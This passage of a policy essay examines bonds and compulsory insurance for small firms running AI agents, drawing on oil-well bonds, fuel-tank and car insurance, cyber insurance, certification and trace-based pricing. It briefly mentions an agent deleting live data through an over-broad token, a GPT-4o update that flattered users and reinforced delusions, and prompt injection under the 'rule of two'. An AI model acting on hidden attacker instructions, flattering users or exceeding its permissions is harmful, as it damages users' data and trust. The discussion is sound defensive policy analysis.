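The Texas bonds worked even though they were too small to pay for the damage. Oil & Gas Watch reports that companies bonding their wells individually pay $2 per foot of depth, while the Commission estimated in 2024 that plugging costs averaged about $16 per foot. At those rates, a 5,000-foot well would have a $10,000 bond but cost about $80,000 to plug. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared bonds with the average cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 states and found that the bonds fell short in 11.

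Small bonds also give firms a reason to sell old wells. In the 2026 working paper *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Owners sold low-revenue wells especially often, and tended to sell them to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, the wells kept producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. Some buyers may have had lower operating costs, but the fall in plugging suggests that wells were sold partly because the buyers were less likely to ever pay for the clean-up.

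In Texas in 2002, wells moved the other way, from small firms to larger ones. A new requirement can push an activity towards firms that can pay, and later sales can then move the liabilities back to firms that can't. A study covering only the first few years could miss the later shift.

American law has long required mining companies to restore the land when they finish, but *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes companies that dodge, delay or abandon this duty. It also describes dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky.

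Some states have responded by linking the size of the bond to the risk. Ho recommends basing it on features that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and distance from groundwater. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The Texas legislature instead passed a bill in 2025 that directly requires operators to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years, as the Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

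### Private insurance for fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, US federal rules have required tank owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Private insurance was unavailable or very expensive when the programme began, so almost every state set up a public fund that owners could use instead, according to North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality.

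A typical fund charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's condition, and got most of its money from a fuel tax. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners had to find private insurance.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) used this split to test whether insurance works better when its price reflects risk. One large insurer charged a basic premium ranging from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It gave a 10% discount for each of several extra precautions and charged 10% to 20% more after a leak.

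The data covered about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana from 1990 to 2003. In Michigan, the yearly number of leaks fell from 6.51 per 100 sites before 1995 to 2.56 afterwards. In Illinois, it fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's fall was larger by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or nearly a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that difference amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in clean-up costs. The difference was even larger between Michigan and Indiana, which, like Illinois, kept its fund.

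Yin and colleagues could also separate the effect of greater care from the effect of closures, which Boomhower's published comparisons do less clearly. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period, which got rid of more of their old tanks than similar sites in Illinois did. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak. Higher premiums for old tanks would produce this pattern.

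The main doubt is that Michigan started with more old tanks. Federal rules required all owners to protect their tanks against corrosion or close them by December 1998, so Michigan's leak rate could have fallen more than Illinois's under any insurance system. But catching up would only have brought Michigan's rate down to Illinois's, and it ended slightly lower.

Another possibility is that owners hid leaks from their private insurers to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and inspectors would probably find the leak when the tank was removed. They accept that a comparison of so few states can't be conclusive and call for a repeat study in the nine other states that closed their funds between 1996 and 2007.

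The study shows that the way cover is priced can matter a great deal even when the amount is the same. Because both systems met the same federal requirement, it provides little evidence on whether $1 million of cover is better than none. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also point out, in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, that a regulator can check an insurance certificate far more easily than whether every station looks after its tanks.

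Michigan later abandoned its private system, and by 2018 the state was again running a fund to reimburse tank owners. The fund received about $20 million a year from a fuel fee, according to a presentation by its administrator, Reisner (2018).

### Compulsory car insurance

Car insurance is the most familiar financial requirement, and the evidence that it prevents harm is the weakest. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. The number of states with compulsory insurance rose from 22 in 1975 to 45 in 1997, so the researchers could compare states before and after adoption.

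Many states introduced compulsory insurance together with no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other. To avoid confusing the effects of the two, Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of compulsory insurance only in places and years without no-fault laws.

The compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. States that checked for insurance when drivers registered their cars reduced it by a further 1.7 points. Most uninsured drivers therefore stayed uninsured, even though the laws covered vehicles the states already registered.

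Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that when the law pushed people into buying insurance, each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased traffic deaths by about 2%. They attribute this to moral hazard, meaning that people drove less carefully once they were insured.

But the laws' direct effect on deaths was unclear. Deaths went up, went down or showed no reliable change, depending on which years and enforcement measures the comparison included. If the 2% estimate were right, a 2.4-point fall in uninsured drivers should have raised deaths by almost 5%, enough to be visible. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid being caught, which might hide some of the increase. But the 2% estimate also relies on the overall change in deaths after the laws, so it should already reflect any such caution. The moral hazard is plausible,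 but its size is very uncertain.

The results for no-fault laws support the same conclusion. These laws limit drivers' liability, and they increased deaths by about 6% compared with compulsory insurance alone. Drivers seem to respond to how much they might have to pay in court after an accident, even though they already risk their own lives on the road.

Insurance affects more than traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia stress that it also compensates some victims who would otherwise get little or nothing. A state could reasonably accept some moral hazard in exchange, but potential victims might still be worse off if accidents became more common and insurance covered only part of their losses.

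### Leaving, taking care and paying victims

The three requirements had different effects:

| Requirement | Did risky parties leave? | Did the others take more care? | Did victims recover more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas bonds | Yes, mainly small producers | Probably, but nobody knows how much | Not measured, though the state inherited fewer orphan wells |
| Private tank insurance in Michigan | Yes, leak-prone sites in particular | Yes, accounting for about half of the advantage over Illinois | Not measured, and the public fund also paid for clean-ups |
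| Compulsory car insurance | Not measured | Newly insured drivers probably took less | Probably, because more drivers had insurance |

These results broadly fit Shavell's theory. Insurers can see a tank's age and construction, and owners improved their tanks when premiums depended on those features. Insurers in the 1980s could see a driver's past accidents but not how fast the driver drove on a given evening, and insurance seems to have made some drivers less careful.

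These findings also fit the wider evidence on insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats it as undisputed that insurers sometimes reduce harm overall, and focuses on when they do. Critics have found insurers that underpriced coverage to win customers, or that rewarded paperwork instead of safety. The fuel tank study is one of the better examples of insurance reducing harm.

Each of the three requirements let people rely on a bond or insurance, so none tested only their own assets. The evidence that small producers left Texas supports part of the theory behind asset tests, but none of these studies shows what would happen if only a firm's own money counted.

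### How AI agents compare

The requirements were easier to design and enforce in these older fields because regulators could count the activity, trace the owner, estimate the losses and tell what a careful owner would do. With AI agents, regulators can do each of these only in part.

Wells, tanks and cars are easy to count. A company has to bury a new tank, and the three states in the fuel tank study kept records of nearly every one. Counting agents would be a poor way to measure risk, because one agent may do as much work as a hundred others. A requirement of $10,000 per agent would mostly encourage firms to give each agent more work. Payments and access credentials would be better units, because banks and hosting companies already record them. A rule could require financial backing for each credential that can delete live data, just as Texas sets its requirement for wells by the foot.

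Owners can be difficult to trace even for physical objects, and ProPublica reports that regulators have yet to find many of the country's orphan wells. But a tank stays in place when its owner disappears, and Texas could refuse to renew a producer's licence. A developer that sells access to its model knows which account is running an agent, so it could ask for proof of insurance before allowing risky actions. If a firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, there may be no record of who is running the agent. Experience with car insurance suggests that many people will ignore a requirement unless somebody checks for it at a point they can't avoid, such as registration.

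Losses in the older fields fall within a fairly narrow range. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Cleaning up a tank leak costs about $125,000 on average, so $1 million of cover is ample for most leaks. By contrast, payments are the only agent actions that come with a stated amount. The loss from deleting a database could range from a few hours' work to the value of every business that relies on the data.

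The precautions against a fuel leak are also well known, and owners can prove they have taken them. Some precautions for agents are similar. A separate backup and a narrow credential are a little like a double-walled tank, because an outsider can check for them without watching the agent work. The agent's behaviour is more like driving, because it varies from one task to the next. And while a steel tank takes years to corrode, a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

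### Which findings carry over

The Texas experience most clearly shows that even a modest financial requirement can drive out many of the smallest firms, and the same would probably happen to small firms that run AI agents. Their work need not disappear. In Texas, larger producers took over the best leases. Similarly, a small business could stop running its own agent and buy the same service from a provider with enough financial backing.

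It is less certain that moving the work to a few providers would reduce harm. The larger Texas producers had better environmental records, but nobody has yet shown that large deployers of agents are safer than small ones. Concentrating the work would also increase the risk of correlated losses, which a leaking tank in Michigan does not create.

The result for fuel tanks should carry over best to fixed precautions such as backups and credentials. If deployers could cut their premiums substantially by adding a separate backup, many would probably add one, just as tank owners replaced old steel tanks. The size of the improvement in Michigan is not a useful forecast for AI agents, because it depended on a lot of ageing equipment that owners already knew how to replace.

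The tank funds also show the risk of requiring insurance too early. Congress required it before private insurers were ready to sell it at a reasonable price, and states filled the gap with funds that charged everyone the same. If governments required insurance for agents today, they might face the same pressure from small businesses. A public fund with a flat fee would keep those businesses running and might pay victims, but it would not encourage the businesses to be careful.

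Moral hazard could be greater or smaller for deployers than for drivers. Drivers risk injury themselves, while a deployer whose agent harms strangers may lose only money, so insurance could remove most of its reason to take care. But insurance could hardly make the hypothetical firm with $200,000 more careless, since it already takes no precautions.

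## Whether insurers can tell how carefully an agent is run

Compulsory insurance can make a poor firm careful, but only if the insurer can tell that the firm is careful and lowers its premium enough in return. In the worked example, the careless firm with $200,000 would pay about $48,500 a year for enough cover to bring its backing to $5 million. Precautions cost $15,000 a year and reduce the firm's own expected liability by about $900, so the insurer would have to cut the premium by at least 29% to make them worthwhile for the firm. A fair discount would be about 60%, because the precautions cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%.

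Discounts in other fields are smaller than that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AIUC-led report that GovAI summarised, reports discounts of up to 25% for cyber insurance clients with excellent security. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40%, based on engineers' safety reports. The example firm would take precautions for a 40% discount but not for a 25% one. An insurer will offer a discount that large only if it has good evidence that the precautions exist.

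### What an insurer needs to see

A clean record is poor evidence of care when disasters are rare. A careless firm with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 96% for a careful firm. The insurer therefore has to examine the precautions themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests most of the evidence in this table:

| What the insurer checks | Useful evidence | Why the evidence may mislead |
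|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted | Access settings and live credentials | The deployer may have forgotten a powerful token |
| Human review | How often reviewers overrule the agent | Reviewers may approve requests without reading them |
| Testing | Logs of tests before release | Live work may differ from the test |
| Model changes | Version records and proof that the firm can undo an update | Results from an old version may not hold for a new one |
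| Past incidents | Logs of failures and near misses | Firms may not record their mistakes |

The report also advises insurers to find out who manages the firm's AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent that can do all three could follow an attacker's hidden instructions and send the attacker private data.

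Asking the deployer is the cheapest way to gather this information, but it would probably have failed with PocketOS. If an insurer had asked whether the agent could delete live data, Crane could honestly have answered no, because he didn't know what his token allowed. The insurer would have needed to inspect the token's settings at Railway to find out.

### How insurers encourage care

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven ways liability insurers act like regulators, including pricing, choosing clients, doing research and working with public regulators. An insurer's main tools for regulating a small deployer are premiums, deductibles, audits, conditions of cover and refusal to insure.

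Deductibles, which make the client pay the first part of any loss, work badly for judgment-proof firms. With a $50,000 deductible, the precautions in the example would save the firm only 0.6% of $50,000, or $300 a year. Even if the deductible equaled everything the firm owned, the precautions would save it only $1,200 a year.

Audits cost money, so insurers often check a client's answers only after a claim. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, explains that the insurer can then cancel the policy if the client misrepresented something important. The threat of cancellation discourages lying without the expense of investigating every applicant. But a firm with $200,000 has little to lose from cancellation after a $5 million accident, and its victims could lose their main source of compensation. A compulsory scheme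 would need to make the insurer pay victims first and seek repayment from the client afterwards, as British law does for self-driving cars.

Setting conditions and refusing cover are stronger tools. An insurer can require a separate backup before it sells a policy, and if the law makes insurance compulsory, a firm that no insurer will cover can't run the agent.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

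Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer has good information about losses and keeps the savings when a client becomes safer after buying a policy. It can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each client judge whether the precaution is worth the cost, so it doesn't have to decide whether every client needs it.

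Their Cato Institute article reports that car insurers often took 20% off the premium for owners who installed Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also cites some evidence suggesting that basing workers' compensation premiums on an employer's past claims made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

Monitoring can also change behaviour directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American drivers who let insurers track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but volunteers also became 30% safer once tracking began. An agent's actions are at least as easy to record as a driver's.

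The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical of the broader claim. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) summarises the sceptics' main objection, which is that insurers mostly correct a problem that insurance creates. Suppose an uninsured firm causes $20,000 a year in expected harm, insurance makes it careless and raises that to $50,000, and the insurer's monitoring then lowers it to $30,000. The public is still worse off than without insurance, even though the monitoring works.

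This objection is much stronger for a wealthy firm that was careful because its own money was at stake than for a judgment-proof deployer like the example firm, which takes no precautions even without insurance.

Insurers can also reduce their own losses without reducing harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose appointed lawyers, after an incident, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce what the insurer pays while making the next incident more likely. Avraham and Porat (2023) write in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers' ransom payments help hackers fund further attacks, which increase demand for insurance. The ransom problem concerns crime more than accidents like the one at PocketOS, but the incentive to hide evidence applies to both.

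### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest large test of whether insurers can make software users more careful. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward clients for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen.

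They find that most cyber insurers base prices on a company's revenue and industry, and rely on questionnaires to learn about its security. A company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Insurers also lacked data because many incidents went unreported, and hackers changed their methods in response to new defences. A surge in ransomware claims around 2020 surprised insurers and led to large price rises.

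Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI. They doubt that premiums will reward safer firms, because data on past harm is scarce and soon out of date, and AI systems are even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. They recommend that governments require companies to test their systems and report harm now instead of waiting for insurers to do the job.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says insurers' caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard.

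The evidence that these efforts reduced harm is suggestive but weak. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares insurers' loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums. The gap between the market's best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. The report attributes this to better choice of clients and better security requirements. But an insurer can lower its loss ratio by choosing safer clients or charging more, without making anyone safer.

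A survey of German businesses in the same report found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Insured firms may have had better security to begin with, so this comparison doesn't show how much insurance helped either.

An insurance market can be profitable whether or not insurers can tell how carefully an agent is run. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put the American cyber insurance business at $16.5 billion. AI insurance could grow just as large even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right, because prices based on revenue and industry can be accurate enough on average to keep insurers solvent. Allen observes that cyber insurance matured without a verification system that would have let insurers control risk instead of just pricing it.

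Precautions against agent accidents should be easier for insurers to assess than precautions against hackers in one respect, because accidents don't adapt to get around them. An access token with narrow permissions or a separate backup protects against many accidents. Insurers' experience with cyber cover is more worrying for precautions that depend on how an agent behaves, since a new model can change that behaviour.

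### When insurers make the effort

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout groups the conditions that affect insurers' efforts under the client, the risk, the insurer and the market. Applied to small deployers, they give a mixed picture:

| Factor | Insurers do more when | Small firms that run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The client is large and buys a lot of cover | Each firm buys little, so a close inspection may cost too much |
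| Risk | Losses are large and appear quickly, the law is clear and technology is stable | A deletion is obvious at once, but models change fast and there is little case law |
| Insurer | It specialises in the field or its policyholders own it | Specialists have entered the market |
| Market | Few insurers compete, so each keeps more of the benefit of its safety work | Several start-ups compete |

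Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. The example firm needs less than $5 million of cover, so it would probably get a questionnaire and a standard price unless the insurer could check its precautions very cheaply.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will use detailed audits at first and automatic monitoring later. Model developers and cloud companies could tell insurers which model a client uses, how often its agent takes high-impact actions, and whether human approval steps work as intended. Insurers already use automatic scans to assess cyber risks in minutes, which has made policies for small businesses cheaper to sell.

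No single company sees everything that matters, so an insurer would need records from hosts such as Railway as well as from the developer.

The report also suggests using AI agents to help assess clients. This could make small policies affordable, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same problems. Simple software that reads a token's permissions avoids this risk and is probably enough to check many basic precautions.

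### Certification and AIUC-1

An insurer can rely on a certificate instead of inspecting every client from scratch. AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is a standard for systems built on language models, especially agents that businesses use. Its detailed technical requirements cover security, safety and reliability. For example, firms must guard against invented answers through steps such as filtering out unsupported claims and showing users the sources.

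Firms seeking the AIUC-1 certificate must pass evaluations by a third party. The standard requires performance tests every quarter, and AIUC revises it just as often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with three alternatives: STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, ISO 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST.

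| Standard | Offers a certificate? | Sets a pass mark for performance? | Treatment of invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes | Requires specific safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Yes | No | Requires general checks on output |
| ISO 42001 | Yes | No | Doesn't mention them, but requires general checks that the system works |
| NIST framework | No | No | Recommends safeguards |

AIUC has an interest in this comparison because the report's lead author, Trout, works for the company, and the company's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, are co-authors. The three also argued for insurance as a safety tool in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The report discloses the conflict and describes AIUC-1's drawbacks, including its heavier burden on firms. Co-authors from outside the company reviewed the comparison for accuracy but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better.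 Because the comparison uses only the standards' published text, it can't show whether certified agents cause less harm.

AIUC also insures the agents it certifies, so it gains from both certification and insurance if businesses come to treat AIUC-1 as proof of safety. Insurance losses would discourage it from certifying leniently, but only if it bears a substantial share of them itself.

Performance tests are also much better at finding common faults than rare disasters. Suppose the example agent does 10,000 jobs a year and has a 1% yearly risk of disaster. That is one disaster in every million jobs, so a test of 1,000 jobs would show no disaster 99.9% of the time, even if the firm were careless. Testers can look for rare failures by deliberately trying to make the system misbehave (red teaming) or by feeding it faulty data to see whether it stops safely. These tests can reveal how much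 damage is possible, but they don't give an insurer a reliable yearly probability of disaster.

The certificate also has to cover the company that runs the agent. If Cursor had earned one for its coding agent, an insurer would have learned little about the token in PocketOS's files. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that certification is only a starting point, since the same agent is far more dangerous when trading shares than when summarising documents.

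### Pricing from an agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes that insurers price risk from traces, which are records of an agent's actions. The method scores each action on five features, including how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, and how clearly the insurer could attribute a loss to it. An action that can't change anything, such as reading a file, scores zero.

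The method then combines the trace with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim:

L = p · v · (1 − r) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here p is the probability of a loss, v reflects how clearly the agent caused it, and r is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit, and E the average over possible losses. If there is a 1% chance of a $5 million loss with a clear cause, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and no further share kept by the customer, the expected claim is $10,000 and the expected harm is $50,000.

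The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer. When every customer of the same product paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700 per job. Using traces and customer details to set the price reduced the error to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and subsidised some financial firms by up to $55,000. In a further simulation, the overcharged customers left, which pushed up the price for everyone who remained.

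Better pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, because it changed only who paid for them. The researchers measured these losses as the average of the most expensive 5% of cases. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, this average fell by 72%, to about $3,100, when the system could intervene before a risky action. The system sent 18.8% of jobs for review. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but reviewed 51.3% of jobs.

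The coding records are real, but the researchers had no real claims data, so they assigned dollar losses by rule, using public incidents as a guide. The pricing error is low partly because the prices draw on much of the same information as the rules that define the losses. The 72% figure also depends on an assumption about how much harm an intervention prevents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels without changes, which supports the rules but, as the paper acknowledges, does not confirm the dollar amounts.

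In a test on 5,000 coding records, traces predicted failure only modestly. When one failed job was paired with one successful job, the failed one had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68%. That is useful for deciding which jobs to review first, but it's a weak basis for charging one firm far more than another.

Accurate prices also don't guarantee that an insurer can pay its claims. In the simulation, premiums based on traces still left the insurer short in most cases unless it added a heavy charge for rare, large losses. Even with the heaviest charge tested, premiums were sufficient only 79.8% of the time, and the charge drove some customers away.

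### Why the agent's role has to be narrow

The paper also proves a result about how many records an insurer needs. Let n be the number of comparable past jobs and d the number of features the insurer has to learn about. With probability at least 1 − δ, the improvement from using traces is at least

Δ − K√[(d ln n + ln(1/δ))/n],

where Δ is the improvement that unlimited data would bring and K depends on the possible size of the losses and features. The insurer can count on an improvement only if n is large compared with d. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the records it needs, and halving Δ roughly quadruples them.

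A fixed role keeps d small. For example, an agent that can only issue refunds up to $100 has past jobs that resemble its future ones and a short list of possible actions, which an agent with no fixed role lacks. The paper claims only that an insurer couldn't justify the price of covering an agent with no fixed role or define what the policy covers, not that nobody could predict the agent's losses.

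The proof assumes that jobs are independent and that risk stays the same from one job to the next. A model update can break both assumptions by making old records obsolete and causing many agents to fail together. So the result is more useful as a reason to limit roles than as a formula for how much data is enough.

The limits also have to restrict what the agent is able to do, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The actions an insurer has to price depend more on the agent's credentials than on its job description, so narrowing those credentials makes the agent safer and easier to insure.

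### Insurers that control permissions

An insurer that controls an agent's permissions doesn't need to measure every aspect of the client's care. It can refuse to cover an agent whose token can delete live data, or require software that blocks such deletions until a person approves them. Harbor, which combines blocking software with insurance, is trying to build a business on this approach, according to Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

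Such control could also help more firms get insurance. In the simulation from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, adding intervention raised the share of jobs worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5% when the charge for rare losses was high. On the real coding records, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%, because most of those jobs were already worth insuring.

Taking control creates a legal risk for the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers can face liability when they do serious work to reduce a client's risk, which may discourage them from trying. For example, an insurer that approved a harmful deletion would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

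An insurer also has too little reason to block actions whose harm exceeds what it would pay. Suppose an action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, and a $20 review would prevent that loss. The review is worthwhile for society because the expected harm is $50. But if the policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer expects to save only $10, so it will allow the action without a review.

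## Harms too large or too widely shared to be backed by money

Money can cover an accident as small as the $5 million loss in the worked example, because an insurer with thousands of clients can pay for the few that have such an accident in any year. This fails if the loss is bigger than any firm or insurer could pay, if it strikes thousands of deployers at once, or if nobody knows how likely it is. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk, including a limit on the largest possible loss and some way of assessing the odds.

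One disaster could combine all of these problems, but they need different remedies. More capital helps with a very large loss. It helps much less when the odds are unknown, because nobody can say how much capital is enough or what to charge for it. When losses share a cause, limiting how far a single failure can spread may be cheaper than raising the money to cover the losses.

### Why pooling fails when losses share a cause

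*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* includes a simple model of correlated losses. Each year there is a chance q of a common failure, such as a faulty model update. The average loss per firm is m₁ in a year with the failure and m₀ in a year without it. As the number of insured firms grows, the variance of the average loss per firm approaches

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. In an ordinary insurance pool, the variance of the average loss per firm shrinks towards zero as more firms join, because one firm's bad luck offsets another's good luck. Here, adding firms makes it more certain that the average loss will be close to m₁ in a bad year and m₀ in a good one, but it doesn't affect whether the year is good or bad.

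Suppose q is 1%, and each firm loses $1,000,000 in a year with the common failure and $1,000 in any other year. The expected loss is 1% of $1,000,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or about $11,000 per firm. The standard deviation is about $99,000, however many firms join. If each firm instead had its own separate 1% chance of the large loss, the expected loss would be the same, but pooling would work:

| Insured firms | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate failures | Standard deviation of the average loss, common failure |
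|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $990 | $99,000 |

With 10,000 firms, premiums equal to the expected loss would bring in about $110 million a year. If failures were independent, an insurer with $134 million could pay every claim in 99% of years. A common failure would produce $10 billion in claims in a single year, equal to 91 years of premiums. If the insurer held the remaining $9.9 billion in reserve at a cost of 5% a year, it would have to charge each firm about $60,000 to cover an expected loss of $11,000.

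Insurers can reduce that cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes, since a major hurricane and a widespread agent failure are unlikely to happen in the same year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. A failure shared by many small deployers could therefore be insurable, but at a much higher price than each deployer's risk alone would justify.

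### Where a common failure could start

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

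Many deployers could face losses at the same time even if they use different suppliers. A court ruling could make thousands of them liable for something they all do, or agents from different firms could react to one another in a spiral, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

So far, none of these causes has produced a major insured loss. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and companies usually fix flaws quickly. A backup helps if a model goes offline but is less useful if the model keeps running and makes mistakes that go unnoticed.

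For now, insurers manage the risk with low limits and exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. That would protect insurers from bankruptcy, but a deployer could then have compulsory insurance that doesn't cover the failure most likely to affect everyone at once. A law requiring insurance would have to specify whether such a policy meets the requirement.

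### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose the $5 million accident has a yearly probability somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, and nobody can narrow that range. The fair price of full cover could then be anything from $500 to $50,000 a year. If the insurer charges $50,000, a firm that earns $45,000 a year from its agent will stop using the agent, but if the insurer charges $500, it may not be able to pay its claims.

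Insurers can sometimes judge a risk well with little data on past losses. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little data but were rating the risk of incidents with remarkable accuracy, probably because of their inspections. Agents are harder to study because they change so fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. If an insurer spent a year studying an agent, its clients might already be using a far more capable one by the end.

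### Whether the largest developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI companies. Trout chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere could not have. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain because most of their value lay in software and staff, and they would have needed investors to put in more money during a crisis.

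Anthropic is now far richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its share offering in November raised another $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic could therefore pay $20 billion from cash. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets.

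OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. It has about $50 billion in annualised revenue, but it lost $13.5 billion from operations last quarter and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts its expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion. According to unverified figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, it could cover the liability by selling 1.6% of the company. But investors who hesitate to put in $20 billion for growth would probably be even less willing to pay for damages.

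A larger disaster could bankrupt any of these companies. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion, nearly as much as the $1.1 trillion surplus of all American property and casualty insurers combined. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that catastrophic losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

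For losses of around $20 billion, Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts developers' decisions at least as much as limited assets do. This surprised Trout, whose earlier papers had treated limited assets (the "judgment-proof problem") as the main problem. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is only a guess about two people, but a company that expects to lose everything by falling behind its rivals may not pay much attention to a small chance of a lawsuit, even if it could afford to lose the case.

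### A rich developer behind poor deployers

A developer's wealth helps victims only if the law lets them collect from the developer. Suppose a faulty model update causes a $5 million loss at each of 1,000 deployers like the firm in the worked example. The harm totals $5 billion, but the deployers together own only $200 million. If only the deployers are liable, victims recover 4% of their losses, even if the developer has $131 billion.

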